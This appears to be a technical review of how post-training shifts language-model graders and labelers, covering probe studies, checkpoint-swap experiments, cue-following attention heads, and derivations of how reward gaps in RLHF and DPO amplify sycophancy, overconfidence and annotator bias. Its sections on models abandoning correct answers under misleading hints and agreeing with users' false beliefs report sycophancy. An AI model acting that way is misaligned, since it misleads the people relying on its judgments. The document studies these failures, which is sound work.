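In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the repair happened during the SFT stage. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False".

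The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus seem to have ignored the word "not". A probe trained on plain statements such as "Bokaro is in India" ranked negated statements backwards, as if it detected only whether the city and country belonged together. After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. In these two models, training therefore changed part of how the activations represent truth, as well as how the models use that representation when they answer.

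Post-training hardly changed most models' answers about plain statements on a range of facts. The probes were also imperfect on these statements. OLMo 2's base model had a d' of 1.79 for its answers and 2.15 for the probe, so it had little unused information for training to bring out.

The training data may explain the different results. OLMo 2's SFT data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search relied on text patterns, so it could have missed some. Even if it missed none, the match between data and results would not prove that the true-or-false examples caused the repair.

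A third judgment, whether a hotel review was genuine, fits the explanation only loosely. Probes reached a d' of 2.5 to 3.0, while no model's answers exceeded 0.86 before or after training, so the activations contained much better information than the answers reflected. Post-training mostly removed a tendency to rate positive reviews as truthful more often than negative ones. The tuned models were again lenient, calling 83–92% of the reviews truthful when half were fake.

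### How 2,000 labels set the direction

To test the effect of training data directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data. Some versions also received 1,994 examples of the authorship question about German news articles. The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that more formal articles are AI-written. One control received no extra examples. Another received the same articles with an unrelated question about their topic, to check whether training on judging texts was enough by itself.

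The table shows the resulting d', averaged over three training runs.

| Test texts | No extra examples | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the training source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
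| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on new articles. They also helped with newspaper segments and textbook summaries, which other AI models had written. The two control groups and the random labels produced no such improvement, so the gain came from the information in the correct labels rather than from practice.

Training on the same correct labels pushed the model below chance on the chats. A probe on its activations still reached a d' of 1.32 on these messages, close to the base model's 1.42, so the model had not lost the information. It had learned to base its answers on signs of AI writing that are reliable in news but misleading in chats.

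Laubrock checked this explanation by scoring each chat message with a probe trained on news in the base model, before this fine-tuning. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on word and character patterns in the same news articles predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to have used a signal that the base model already contained.

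Fine-tuning on a couple of thousand labels can make a labeler use information that its answers previously didn't reflect. It may also reverse the model's judgments on a different kind of text, and a test on texts like the training examples could miss that. The experiment doesn't explain why the official SFT made the authorship judgments worse, because its own background training did not reproduce that decline. That training used about 2% of the original conversations and changed only a small set of added weights.

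### Swapping parts between checkpoints

To find which part of a model changed its answers, which probes can't show, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. This is possible because both checkpoints started from the same weights. In Apertus, giving the SFT model the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers restored its judgment of the textbook summaries, raising its score from −0.04 to +0.59, compared with +0.43 for the base model alone. In OLMo 2, it took the first 16 base layers. The weights responsible for the decline were thus in the early and middle layers, not in a final step that words the answer.

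A second kind of swap replaced the activations at chosen positions in the prompt. At layer 16, giving the SFT model the base model's activations for the text changed almost nothing. Swapping the activations for the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference between the two models, raising Apertus to +0.41 and OLMo 2 from −0.50 to +0.04. By the middle of the network, training had changed what these later positions take from the text.

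The results were less consistent in the lower layers, where the text's activations carried part of the decline in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2. For negated statements in OLMo 2, however, inserting the SFT model's layer 12 activations for the statement alone into the base model produced 82% of the repair, even though all the later layers came from the base model. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the improved encoding.

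Some information also became harder to extract near the answer. In four of the six families, probes at the last position of the prompt did worse after post-training on at least one set of texts. In the upper layers of Gemma 3 4B, for example, d' on the textbook summaries fell by 0.90. Results from the combined models also call for caution, because some of these models performed better or worse than both of the checkpoints they came from. Still, the main result resembles the reversal that AlDahoul and Zaki found in OLMo 2, where the internal signal for a poster's status stayed the same while its effect on the verdict changed.

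### Attention heads that follow a misleading hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how a misleading cue can make a model abandon a correct answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of four kinds of cue. The cue stated a wrong opinion, such as "I think the answer is B", credited the model with an earlier answer it had never given, mentioned something irrelevant about a wrong option, or showed the same question already answered incorrectly.

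The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens a position takes information from. On questions where the cue had changed the answer, they replaced the output of selected heads with those heads' output on the same question without the cue. In three tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, replacing eight heads restored 69–92% of the correct answers across all four kinds of cue. Replacing random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. In a fourth model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

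These heads did not need post-training to form. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights for six of them into Tülu 3's SFT model, the model followed the cue about as often as before (81–82% of the time, compared with 80%). Most base models already followed cues in plain text. They seemed less easily swayed in chat format mainly because they rarely answered correctly in that format, which complicates comparisons, as a later section explains.

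Very little training brought the behavior into the chat format. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 200 general assistant conversations, none with a misleading cue. On questions where Meta's tuned Llama follows the cue, the new model followed it 86–94% of the time, compared with 80% for Tülu 3's SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 coding examples had a similar effect. A developer can therefore make a model follow hints in chat without any training data that reward agreement. The 200-example models answered fewer questions correctly without a cue than the full SFT model did, so they were less capable overall.

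The final reinforcement learning stage made models more susceptible to cues that named a wrong option. Gupta and colleagues compared the DPO checkpoint with the final one in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models of several sizes, measuring how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option. This effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The increases ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, whose final stage had changed the weights 45 times less than that of the 8B model, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in large models.

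The researchers then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved its effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. So the last training stage seems to have changed how strongly the model uses a mechanism it already had. The training recipe also matters, since Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B responded less to the cues than the final Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the same base model.

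This is stronger evidence against the last stage than the previous section's results, where agreement with users changed little or fell slightly after DPO. The tasks differ, and small changes in probability are easier to detect than changes in the final answer.

### From multiple choice to grading

Gupta and colleagues did not test graders. Their results probably apply best to a pairwise grader that answers "A" or "B" after reading a prompt that suggests the winner, because that task has nearly the same form as theirs. They apply less well to a grader that writes an assessment. When a user suggested a wrong answer to an open trivia question, replacing the same heads restored only 15.6% of the correct answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing random heads restored up to 7.1% and 5.4%, respectively.

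When Tülu 3 8B reasoned before answering, the share of correct answers it abandoned under a cue fell from 84% to 10% in arithmetic, where it can work out the answer again, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Reasoning may therefore protect a grader from cues more when it checks a calculation than when it judges a factual claim from memory.

Research on graders also finds that their verdicts don't reflect all the available information. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 models on LLMBar, which includes pairs of answers where the better-looking one is worse. The models agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, below chance, while probes on their activations reached 84.6%.

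Much of that gap came from length. On these pairs, always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time, and a probe can learn this rule. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position, formatting and similar features, the probes were right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. This gain is smaller, but it shows that the graders had information about quality that they did not use in their verdicts.

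The probes' advantage nearly disappeared on benchmarks where length doesn't predict the better answer, once the researchers averaged each grader's verdict over both orders of the two answers. In two sets of ratings for Indian languages, where models scored one answer at a time against a rubric, probes did no better than the scores. But *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on a few dozen internal features of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed with expert ratings of summaries better than the models' reported scores did. Whether probes find information that single-answer scores miss may therefore depend on the task, the models or how researchers build the probe.

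Activations can also indicate that a verdict is unstable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), probes on the activations of four graders predicted, before each grader gave its verdict, whether its choice would change if the two answers were swapped. The probes' success doesn't show that the graders themselves use this signal.

None of these three papers establishes whether post-training caused the gap in graders. The gap may have existed before post-training, as it did for negated statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus. The base models' activations separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly, and SFT improved the models' answers.

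## Why would training on preferences move a labeling threshold?

Preference training can move a threshold because it magnifies small differences in reward. If the reward slightly favors "yes" over "no" regardless of the text, the trained model needs less evidence to answer "yes". This mechanism is easier to explain than why a reward learned mostly from chat answers would favor one label over another.

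### How a reward gap becomes a shift in log-odds

In RLHF, a developer trains a model to earn a high reward r while staying close to the model it started from, usually the SFT checkpoint. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A small β allows the model to move far. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best solution to this objective:

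new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

For a grader that can only answer "yes" or "no", dividing one probability by the other removes the rescaling. Taking logarithms gives

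new log-odds of "yes" = old log-odds + [r(yes) − r(no)] / β

The reward gap may differ between items. A simple way to describe it is as a constant b plus a part that grows with the old log-odds:

r(yes) − r(no) = b + a × old log-odds

new log-odds = (1 + a/β) × old log-odds + b/β

The constant b moves the threshold, and a stretches the model's confidence. The table shows both effects for β = 0.1.

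| Old probability of "yes" | New, with b = 0.05 and a = 0 | New, with b = 0.05 and a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 38% | 18% |
| 38% | 50% | 38% |
| 44% | 56% | 50% |
| 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 73% | 82% | 92% |

With a = 0, the model answers "yes" to every item it previously rated above about 38%. With a = 0.1, the cutoff is about 44%, because the stretching also makes the model more confident in its "no" answers. Neither case changes the order of the items, so the ROC curve stays the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the a = 0 shift would lower the criterion of a grader with d' = 2 from 0 to −0.25 and raise the share it reports as harmful from 36% to 43%.

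A very slight preference can cause this. Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. A gap of 0.05 means raters choose "yes" over "no" 51.2% of the time. Dividing by β multiplies the gap by ten, which is why the 50% item rises to 62%. Korbak and colleagues' analysis implies that, without a penalty for departing from the starting model, even the smallest gap would eventually make the grader answer "yes" every time.

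DPO targets the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities before and after preference training, then substituted this into the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The starting model is again usually the SFT checkpoint, so the derivation can't explain shifts that appear during SFT, such as the harsher treatment of older job applicants.

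### Why confidence stretches

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to rate the answer that a base model gave a higher probability as more helpful, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

They model the reward as true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model. In a choice between "yes" and "no", this adds α times the old log-odds to the reward gap, so α corresponds to a. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With β = 0.1, these values would stretch log-odds about sevenfold, much more than the factor of 2.5 in Kadavath and colleagues' temperature correction. But the estimates use average probabilities per token in long answers, so they may not apply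 to one-word labels.

A more accurate reward model would not solve this problem. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve raters' preference for conventional text.

Rewarding correct labels also pushes the model's probabilities further from 50%, as explained earlier. It doesn't move a calibrated model's threshold, because "yes" and "no" earn the same average reward when they are equally likely to be right. The threshold moves only if the reward treats the two labels differently.

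### Few preference pairs involve labeling

Preference datasets rarely include labeling tasks, so the source of such a difference isn't obvious. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) sorted the prompts in several open preference datasets by task. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of four of them, and mathematics was the next largest category. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a collection of 40 million pairs, requests for information and coding together made up over 70%. Data analysis, probably the closest category to labeling, made up 0.44%.

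Preference data can include some labeling. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists classification as one of ten uses in the prompts it collected from users. Developers can also build preference data about labels, as *ClaHF* (2026) does by turning classification datasets into rankings with the correct label first. With typical preference data, however, a threshold shift must come mainly from generalization, in which the model applies what it learned about good answers when it judges other texts.

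After DPO, a developer can always calculate an implied reward gap by multiplying the change in log-odds by β. If the log-odds of "harmful" fell by 1 with β = 0.1, the implied gap is −0.1. That number only restates the shift in different units. Explaining the shift requires evidence that rewards learned from ordinary answers favor particular judgments, which the formula can't provide.

### Reward models that favor high confidence

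Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this kind of generalization in how reward models respond to stated confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They note that reward-model training data generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score. They made two copies of each answer they took from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, one ending with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. In the derivation's terms, high confidence had a positive b that didn't depend on the quality of the answer.

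This preference may come from raters' dislike of hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the human preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Phrases expressing uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so raters weren't rewarding emphasis. The reward model amplified these small differences, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

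*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found other exaggerated preferences of this kind. In comparisons that isolated features such as flattery, preference models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

Leng and colleagues tried two fixes for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm commonly used in RLHF. One of them, PPO-M, adds random high and low confidence scores to copies of preferred and rejected answers. It then fine-tunes the reward model on these copies to score preferred answers higher when they state high confidence and rejected answers higher when they state low confidence.

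PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score, gets the reward r̂ for the answer alone, and adjusts that reward using the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted reward = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − running average) × (s − 0.5)

If the running average of past rewards is 0.4, PPO-C changes a reward of 1.0 to 1.48 at 90% confidence and to 0.52 at 10%. It changes a reward of −0.2 to −0.68 at 90% confidence and to 0.28 at 10%. Neither repair needs answer keys, but PPO-C uses an above-average reward as a sign that the answer is good, so any other bias in the reward model remains.

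The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without step-by-step reasoning. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.208 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
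| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

Both repairs greatly reduced the calibration error by bringing the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy. But the AUC stayed close to chance, so confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

The results are stronger evidence that the repairs work than that PPO worsened calibration. For Llama 3, ordinary PPO had a lower calibration error than SFT in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose.

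Leng and colleagues also added confidence pairs to DPO, and in this case the model's stated confidence did become more informative. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, Mistral 7B's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.60 for ordinary DPO on the same added data.

Later researchers have built calibration into the reward itself. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes penalizing the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty would encourage overconfidence. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 at 70% confidence but only 0.30 at 100%. Squaring the difference, which gives the Brier score, fixes the problem because the average penalty is then 0.21 at 70% confidence and 0.30 at 100%. Both penalties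 require knowing which answers are right.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. It also tests rewards designed to favor overconfidence or underconfidence, and the trained models tended to show the intended bias. A developer can therefore use the reward to influence whether a model errs toward too much or too little confidence.

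### When training increases agreement

A preference for agreement could make a grader lenient, especially when the prompt reveals the verdict the user wants. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimizing a reward increases agreement with false beliefs.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. In the notation used here, their main theorem is

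change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r / β), and the covariance and the average both cover answers from the starting model. Agreement rises if the answers that agree tend to have larger values of exp(r / β), and falls if they tend to have smaller ones. The starting model matters because training can only reweight answers that it already produces.

When training moves the model only a little, the theorem simplifies to a comparison of average rewards. If p is the starting agreement rate,

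change ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β

For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, β is 0.1, and agreeing answers receive 0.05 more reward on average than corrections. Agreement should rise by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5 percentage points. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another, the exact log-odds formula gives a rise of 11 points, to 41%. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would add about 0.6 points. One round of training therefore adds little agreement in a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs, although the increases could add up over repeated rounds.

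Comparing average rewards can predict the wrong direction under stronger optimization, because the exponential gives high rewards much more weight. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections get 0 and 10% get 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so agreement rises under weak optimization, with β at 10. Under stronger optimization, with β at 1, the few corrections with a reward of 5 gain enough weight that agreement falls. The direction of a shift can therefore depend on how strongly a developer optimizes, even with the same reward model.

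Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter for this gap. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds that raters prefer them in these comparisons is positive.

Raters can choose agreement most of the time without meeting this condition, because a few agreeing answers that they strongly reject can outweigh many that they slightly prefer. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine tenths of the comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest. They win 54% overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so the reward favors correction.

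The researchers suggest that raters may favor answers that agree with a mistaken belief in the prompt, either because agreement seems supportive or because the raters share the belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers did not test this prediction.

The researchers measured how common the reward gap is using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that prioritized accuracy. Public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than those that prioritized accuracy.

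One experiment tested the predicted direction by sampling several answers from an SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the user rose on prompts where it earned a higher reward and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

This supports the theory, but the size of the reward gap is less certain. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone or length. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for encouraging language.

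### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the trained model that would stop agreement from rising above its starting level. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here,

λ = max{0, β × ln(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r / β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with a constant reward gap of 0.05, the penalty is also 0.05, and it returns the agreement rate to 30%. If the reward already favors correction, the penalty is zero.

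Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. They did not test this correction in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

For a grader, such a penalty must apply only when agreement would be wrong, because a general penalty for saying "correct" would make the grader reject good answers. The penalty only prevents an increase from the starting level, so any leniency the model learned during SFT would remain.

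### Other routes from answers to labels

A tendency to agree plausibly explains why graders accept bad answers when the prompt suggests that the answers are good. It doesn't explain well why models mislabel tweets shown without a user's opinion, as Zephyr did when it failed to flag most of the offensive ones. At least three other explanations are possible.

A model may learn to avoid harmful or unpleasant words, which would lower the probability of labels such as "hateful". *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which analyzes Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset, provides weak support for this. Preferred answers had a slightly more positive tone, and rejected ones showed slightly more anger. Even these small differences could matter after division by β, if the model generalized them to labels.

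This explanation is easy to test. If the label words themselves cause the shift, replacing them with neutral symbols should remove most of it. Dong and colleagues used reversed questions and found that a preference for the word "no" accounted for most of the apparent caution in only 4 of 16 models. This suggests that words explain some shifts but not most of them.

Another possibility is that raters prefer balanced answers on controversial subjects, and models generalize this to how they label other people's opinions. That would favor "neutral" over "for" and "against", which is consistent with the labelers classifying many anti-abortion tweets as neutral. There is little direct evidence for this explanation.

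A model trained to refuse doubtful requests might also treat doubtful posts as harmful, as Mistral and Qwen seemed to do with hate speech. This caution would have the opposite effect to avoiding harmful words. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that refusals barely distinguished preferred from rejected answers in HH-RLHF, so rewards learned from that dataset may not favor refusals much, though other datasets could differ.

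The shift toward harmless tasks that Nguyen found after DPO could lead a model to flag either fewer or more posts as harmful. It might flag fewer if DPO made it treat harmless outcomes as more likely, or more if DPO made it more sensitive to harm.

Because these routes push in different directions, we can't predict from the derivation whether a grader will become stricter or more lenient. To test this directly, one could train copies of one SFT checkpoint on preference data that differ in only one respect, such as the number of refusals, and measure each copy's sensitivity and criterion on the same posts. The test would also need to control for labeling examples in the data, since Laubrock found that about 2,000 of them could determine the direction of a model's judgments.

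## What happens when a model is trained on a shifted grader's labels?

A model trained on a shifted grader's labels usually learns the shift and often exaggerates it, because the labels don't show which verdicts came from the evidence and which from the grader's bias. Several experiments have shown this after a single round of training. Developers also use newly trained models as graders, so a shift could grow from one generation to the next. Few experiments have tracked a bias over several rounds, and in some of them it stopped growing or shrank.

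### Random errors and shared errors

Random mistakes in labels mostly reduce a new model's confidence, while one-sided mistakes move its threshold. Suppose a grader gives the wrong label 10% of the time, whether the post is harmful or harmless. If a post's true chance of being harmful is 90%, a new model that learns these labels well will estimate it at 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A post at 50% stays at 50%, so the model's threshold doesn't move.

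Suppose the grader labels every harmless post correctly but calls 20% of harmful posts harmless. A post with a true probability p of being harmful gets the label "harmful" with probability 0.8p, so the new model answers "harmful" only when p is above 62.5%. More data doesn't help, because it only lets the model estimate 0.8p more precisely.

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If five graders each mislabel harmful posts 30% of the time, independently of one another, their majority label is wrong 16% of the time. If the five are runs of one model that mislabels the same posts every time, the majority label is still wrong 30% of the time.

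*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about human raters. Raters who work under the same stressful conditions may drift in the same direction, and averaging their votes would preserve the drift. The paper proposes an audit but reports no measurements. The problem is easier to see with AI feedback, since a single model often labels an entire dataset.

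### How DPO exaggerates a shared bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted a known bias in preference data and measured how much of it a model picked up. They took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and signed each answer with a first name that signals a gender and a race. Four of sixty simulated annotators then voted on each pair. The annotators preferred better answers but also favored women's names and Black-coded names, each by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. If two answers are equally good, a bias of 1.0 makes an annotator choose the answer with the favored name 73% of the time.

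The table shows how often the trained models signed with a favored name. BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, is the researchers' correction.

| Model | Favored names | Before preference training | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Women's | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Black-coded | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Women's | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
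| Llama 3.1 8B | Black-coded | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

DPO made the bias much stronger than it was in the votes. One group of 20 annotators had the opposite racial bias, so Black-coded names won only about 67% of the votes between answers that differed only in the names, but the trained models used those names about 99% of the time. This fits the earlier derivation, in which dividing a small reward gap by β turns it into a large change in log-odds.

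Ordinary DPO treats every vote as evidence of quality. BA-DPO adds a number θ for how much the annotators favor a particular attribute, and learns θ together with the model. In the simplest version, all annotators share one θ, and the loss for each pair is

−ln σ(u + θ × D)

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, and u measures how far training has moved the model towards the winning answer and away from the losing one. D is 1 if only the winner has the attribute, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 otherwise. Setting θ to 0 gives ordinary DPO.

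The correction makes each pair's influence on the model proportional to σ(−u − θ × D). At the start of training, u is 0 and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The correction with θ = 1 instead gives a weight of 0.27 to pairs that the favored name won and 0.73 to pairs that it lost. If the answers are equally good, the favored name wins 73% of the pairs. The push towards it is then 0.73 × 0.27 and the push away from it is 0.27 × 0.73, so the two cancel.

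BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused, with no loss of quality according to a separate reward model. It was less effective against a bias from real people. Human annotators in the MultiPref dataset tended to choose longer answers, and DPO lengthened the two models' answers by 96 and 68 tokens. BA-DPO removed only about half of that increase, which may be reasonable because longer answers are sometimes better and nobody knows the ideal length.

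The same annotators favored Markdown formatting about as strongly as they favored length, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used Markdown. So the strength of a bias in the labels doesn't reliably predict how much a model's behavior will shift.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that a bias shared by every annotator can't be detected from votes alone, which show only how annotators differ. If θ falls by some amount for everyone and the true reward for the attribute rises by the same amount, every predicted vote stays the same, so someone has to decide how much of the preference is bias. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was before preference training, so it also keeps any bias from SFT. It can correct bias only toward attributes that a developer has named in advance.

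A method that relies on disagreement between groups of annotators did much worse, removing only 4% to 18% of the shift. When one AI grader supplies all the labels, there is no such disagreement, so finding the grader's bias requires evidence from outside those labels.

### A small test with a real AI grader

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on an AI grader's preferences to make the model's Chinese essays sound less like AI writing. The grader compared pairs of drafts in both orders, and Qian kept the pairs where the two verdicts agreed. The grader chose the shorter draft in 68% of these pairs.

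After DPO on 240 pairs, the model's median output fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. Using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters made the drop smaller but did not prevent it. Qian's explanation is that colloquial writing, which the grader was supposed to prefer, also tends to be shorter. Adding an SFT term on the preferred drafts restored some of the length.

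Training on the labels also had benefits. After the first 89 pairs, the model stopped repeating itself and won 83% of blind comparisons with the original model, counting each tie as half a win. But this was a single small study, and an AI grader also judged the comparisons.

### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Developers have known for years that overconfident AI labels can distort training. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early system in which a language model replaced human raters in comparing answers for harmlessness, while people still compared them for helpfulness. The model read a conversation, two answers and one of 16 written principles, and indicated which answer was less harmful. It produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human ones to train a preference model. The preference model supplied the reward for reinforcement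 learning.

In the basic version, a pretrained model made the comparisons and the researchers used its probabilities as soft labels. These worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1, probably because they were fairly well calibrated. In another version, a model that had already been through RLHF reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually stated which answer was better in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them gave more extreme responses.

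The researchers solved this by clamping the probabilities, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and the researchers adopted a range of 40% to 60%, which improved them further.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 between the two answers. The gap is 1.4 for a label of 80% and only 0.4 for 60%. Clamping labels at 60% therefore keeps any single comparison from pushing the preference model toward a large gap, but it also discards information, because labels of 65% and 99% both become 60%.

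Clamping reduces overconfidence but doesn't correct a one-sided grader. If the grader wrongly rates one kind of answer higher, that answer still gets the higher probability after clamping, and training can still exaggerate the preference. The researchers found that models trained for too long responded too harshly to harmful requests or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

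### Biases that the grader doesn't have

A model can also learn a bias that its grader doesn't have. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a model whose better answers tended to contain a certain word. The grader ranked the answers by quality, so answers with the word usually won, and training couldn't separate the word from the quality. With both PPO and DPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, the grader chose the one without the word 79% of the time.

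The link between the word and quality was essential. In a related test, the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. This selection did not make the word more common when answers containing the word were no better than the others.

Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Training on the biased preference data had less effect on models without the link, raising the word's share from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in another. Still, a developer who finds a bias in a trained model can't assume that the grader had the same bias.

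### A toy model of repeated rounds

Suppose a developer trains a model on a grader's labels, uses the new model as the next grader, and repeats the process. A simple equation illustrates what could happen to the threshold. The numbers are invented, not estimates from real models:

new offset = b₀ + g × last offset

The offset is how far the criterion, c, has moved from where the developer wants it. The constant b₀ is the shift that one round of training adds even when the labels are unshifted. The carry-over, g, is how much of the grader's offset the new model inherits. When g = 1, the new model copies the whole offset. When g is above 1, it exaggerates the offset, as DPO did with the names. The table starts from an unshifted grader with b₀ = 0.2.

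| Carry-over | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | Settles at 0.40 |
| g = 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.07 | Keeps growing |
| g = 1.2, half the labels from an unshifted source | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 | Settles at 0.50 |

If g is below 1, the offset settles at b₀ / (1 − g). In the last row, only half the labels carry the grader's offset, so the effective carry-over is 0.6 and the offset settles at 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

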